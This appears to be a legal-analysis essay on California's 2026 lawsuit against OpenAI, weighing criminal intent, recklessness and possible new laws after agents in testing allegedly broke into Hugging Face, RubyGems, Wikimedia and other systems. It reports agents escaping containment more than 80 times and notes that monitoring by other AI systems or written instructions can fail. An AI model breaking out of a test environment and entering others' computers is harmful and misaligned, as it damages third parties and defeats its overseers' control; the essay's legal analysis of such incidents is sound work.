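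California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, and that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it ran its tests. The caption of the complaint names two legal grounds, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, neither of which is a computer-crime statute. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the same two grounds.

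The state's wording fits those grounds. The state accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing" advanced models without the necessary safeguards, so the alleged knowledge is about the development, not the break-in. It also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and foreseeability is a negligence concept. Public nuisance covers conditions that threaten the community, and the state can pursue it without showing that anyone at OpenAI wanted to enter Hugging Face.

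Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, and he seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on what counts as a violation. Penalties would come to $200,000 for eighty incidents, a small sum for OpenAI, but $2.5 billion for a million misled users.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. Anthropic's disclosure supports the claim that OpenAI was not alone, but this is a limited defence. No lab can later claim to be surprised by a problem that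 every lab knows about. A whole industry can also be too slow to take a sensible precaution, which is why Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable in 1932 for failing to carry working radios, although few owners supplied them.

As of early December 2026, no federal or state prosecutor appears to have charged either company over the intrusions. Federal prosecutors still have time, since the general time limit for charging federal crimes is five years. President Trump's June order does not make an unintended entry illegal.

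### Would the next break-in be a knowing act?

According to California, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists outside targets including the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems.

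In some of the 80 incidents, agents attacked OpenAI's own systems rather than breaking into another organization's. The figure also doesn't show what OpenAI knew in July. The state alleges that OpenAI and others identified many of the similar attacks only after the one on Hugging Face, and a person's guilt depends on what he knew when he acted. The incidents would therefore be stronger evidence in a case about OpenAI's next test than in one about its last.

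Suppose a company plans 1,000 tests, each with a one in a hundred chance that an agent breaks into a stranger's computer. The company should expect about ten break-ins, and the chance of having none is about one in 23,000. It does not know which test will go wrong or who the victim will be, but it can be practically certain that at least one break-in will happen. If better containment cuts the risk to one in 10,000 per test, the chance of any break-in falls to about 10%.

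The 1986 Senate committee counted practical certainty as knowledge, so the company with the leaky tests looks like a knowing wrongdoer. I think a court would still hesitate to treat it as one.

A builder who puts up hundreds of towers can be almost sure that some worker will die, but nobody charges him with knowingly killing. Courts usually ask what a person knew about a particular act and its likely victims, which also helps the remote-control company with a thousand unknown criminals among its customers. But the builder has normally taken the precautions the law requires, so the comparison would be much weaker for a developer that repeated a leaky test without changing it.

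The CFAA also requires intentional access, so knowledge alone is not enough. A judge could treat practical certainty as intent, as Justice Sotomayor suggested in the *Cox* case, but the phrase "conscious objective" in the 1986 report supports a narrower reading, and the rule of lenity would favor the defendant. The earlier incidents could matter more under California's section 502, which requires only knowledge.

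They make recklessness easier to prove. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites METR's testimony to Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. After July, a company that relies on instructions alone knows that instructions can fail.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, the risks they considered and who approved it. They think this record can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness, and it can be if the company then took sensible precautions. Otherwise the record proves that somebody saw the danger and went ahead, which is the definition of recklessness.

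### Changing the law

A legislature that wanted to punish what happened in July would have to apply the recklessness standard to the entry as well as the damage. For example, it could criminalize running software with instructions to break into computers while consciously disregarding a serious risk that the software will enter computers outside the test.

Federal law already goes further than that for pollution. Under the Clean Water Act, a person who negligently lets oil into a river can go to prison for up to a year. Edward Hanousek supervised a railroad project in Alaska in 1994 when a contractor's backhoe operator punctured an oil pipeline beside the Skagway River. Hanousek was at home, but a jury convicted him, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in 1999, partly because people who work with dangerous materials should expect strict rules. Lawmakers could apply the same reasoning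 to people who run hacking models.

Lori Drew's case raises an objection to a recklessness test. A pipeline crew can learn the accepted ways to protect a pipe, but there is no settled standard for containing an AI agent, so each prosecutor would decide afterwards how much containment was enough. Requiring that the developer "consciously" disregarded the risk helps, because it excludes people who did not see the risk. A statute that listed minimum precautions would give even fairer warning, although the list might soon be out of date.

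Other bills would change developers' civil liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, if the developers publish certain information about those products. It would not protect reckless developers, and it would not have protected OpenAI from a suit by Hugging Face, which was a victim, not a professional's client. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems as they can over other defective products. Neither bill would change the mental states that section 1030 requires for a crime.

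A narrower protection could address the worry that prosecutions would discourage companies from disclosing break-ins. The Federal Aviation Administration waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA program within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI tests could protect a developer that promptly tells the owners of any computer its models have entered. It would have rewarded Anthropic for searching its records, at least for the two organizations that had not noticed the break-ins, but would have done little for OpenAI, which heard about the attack from the victim.
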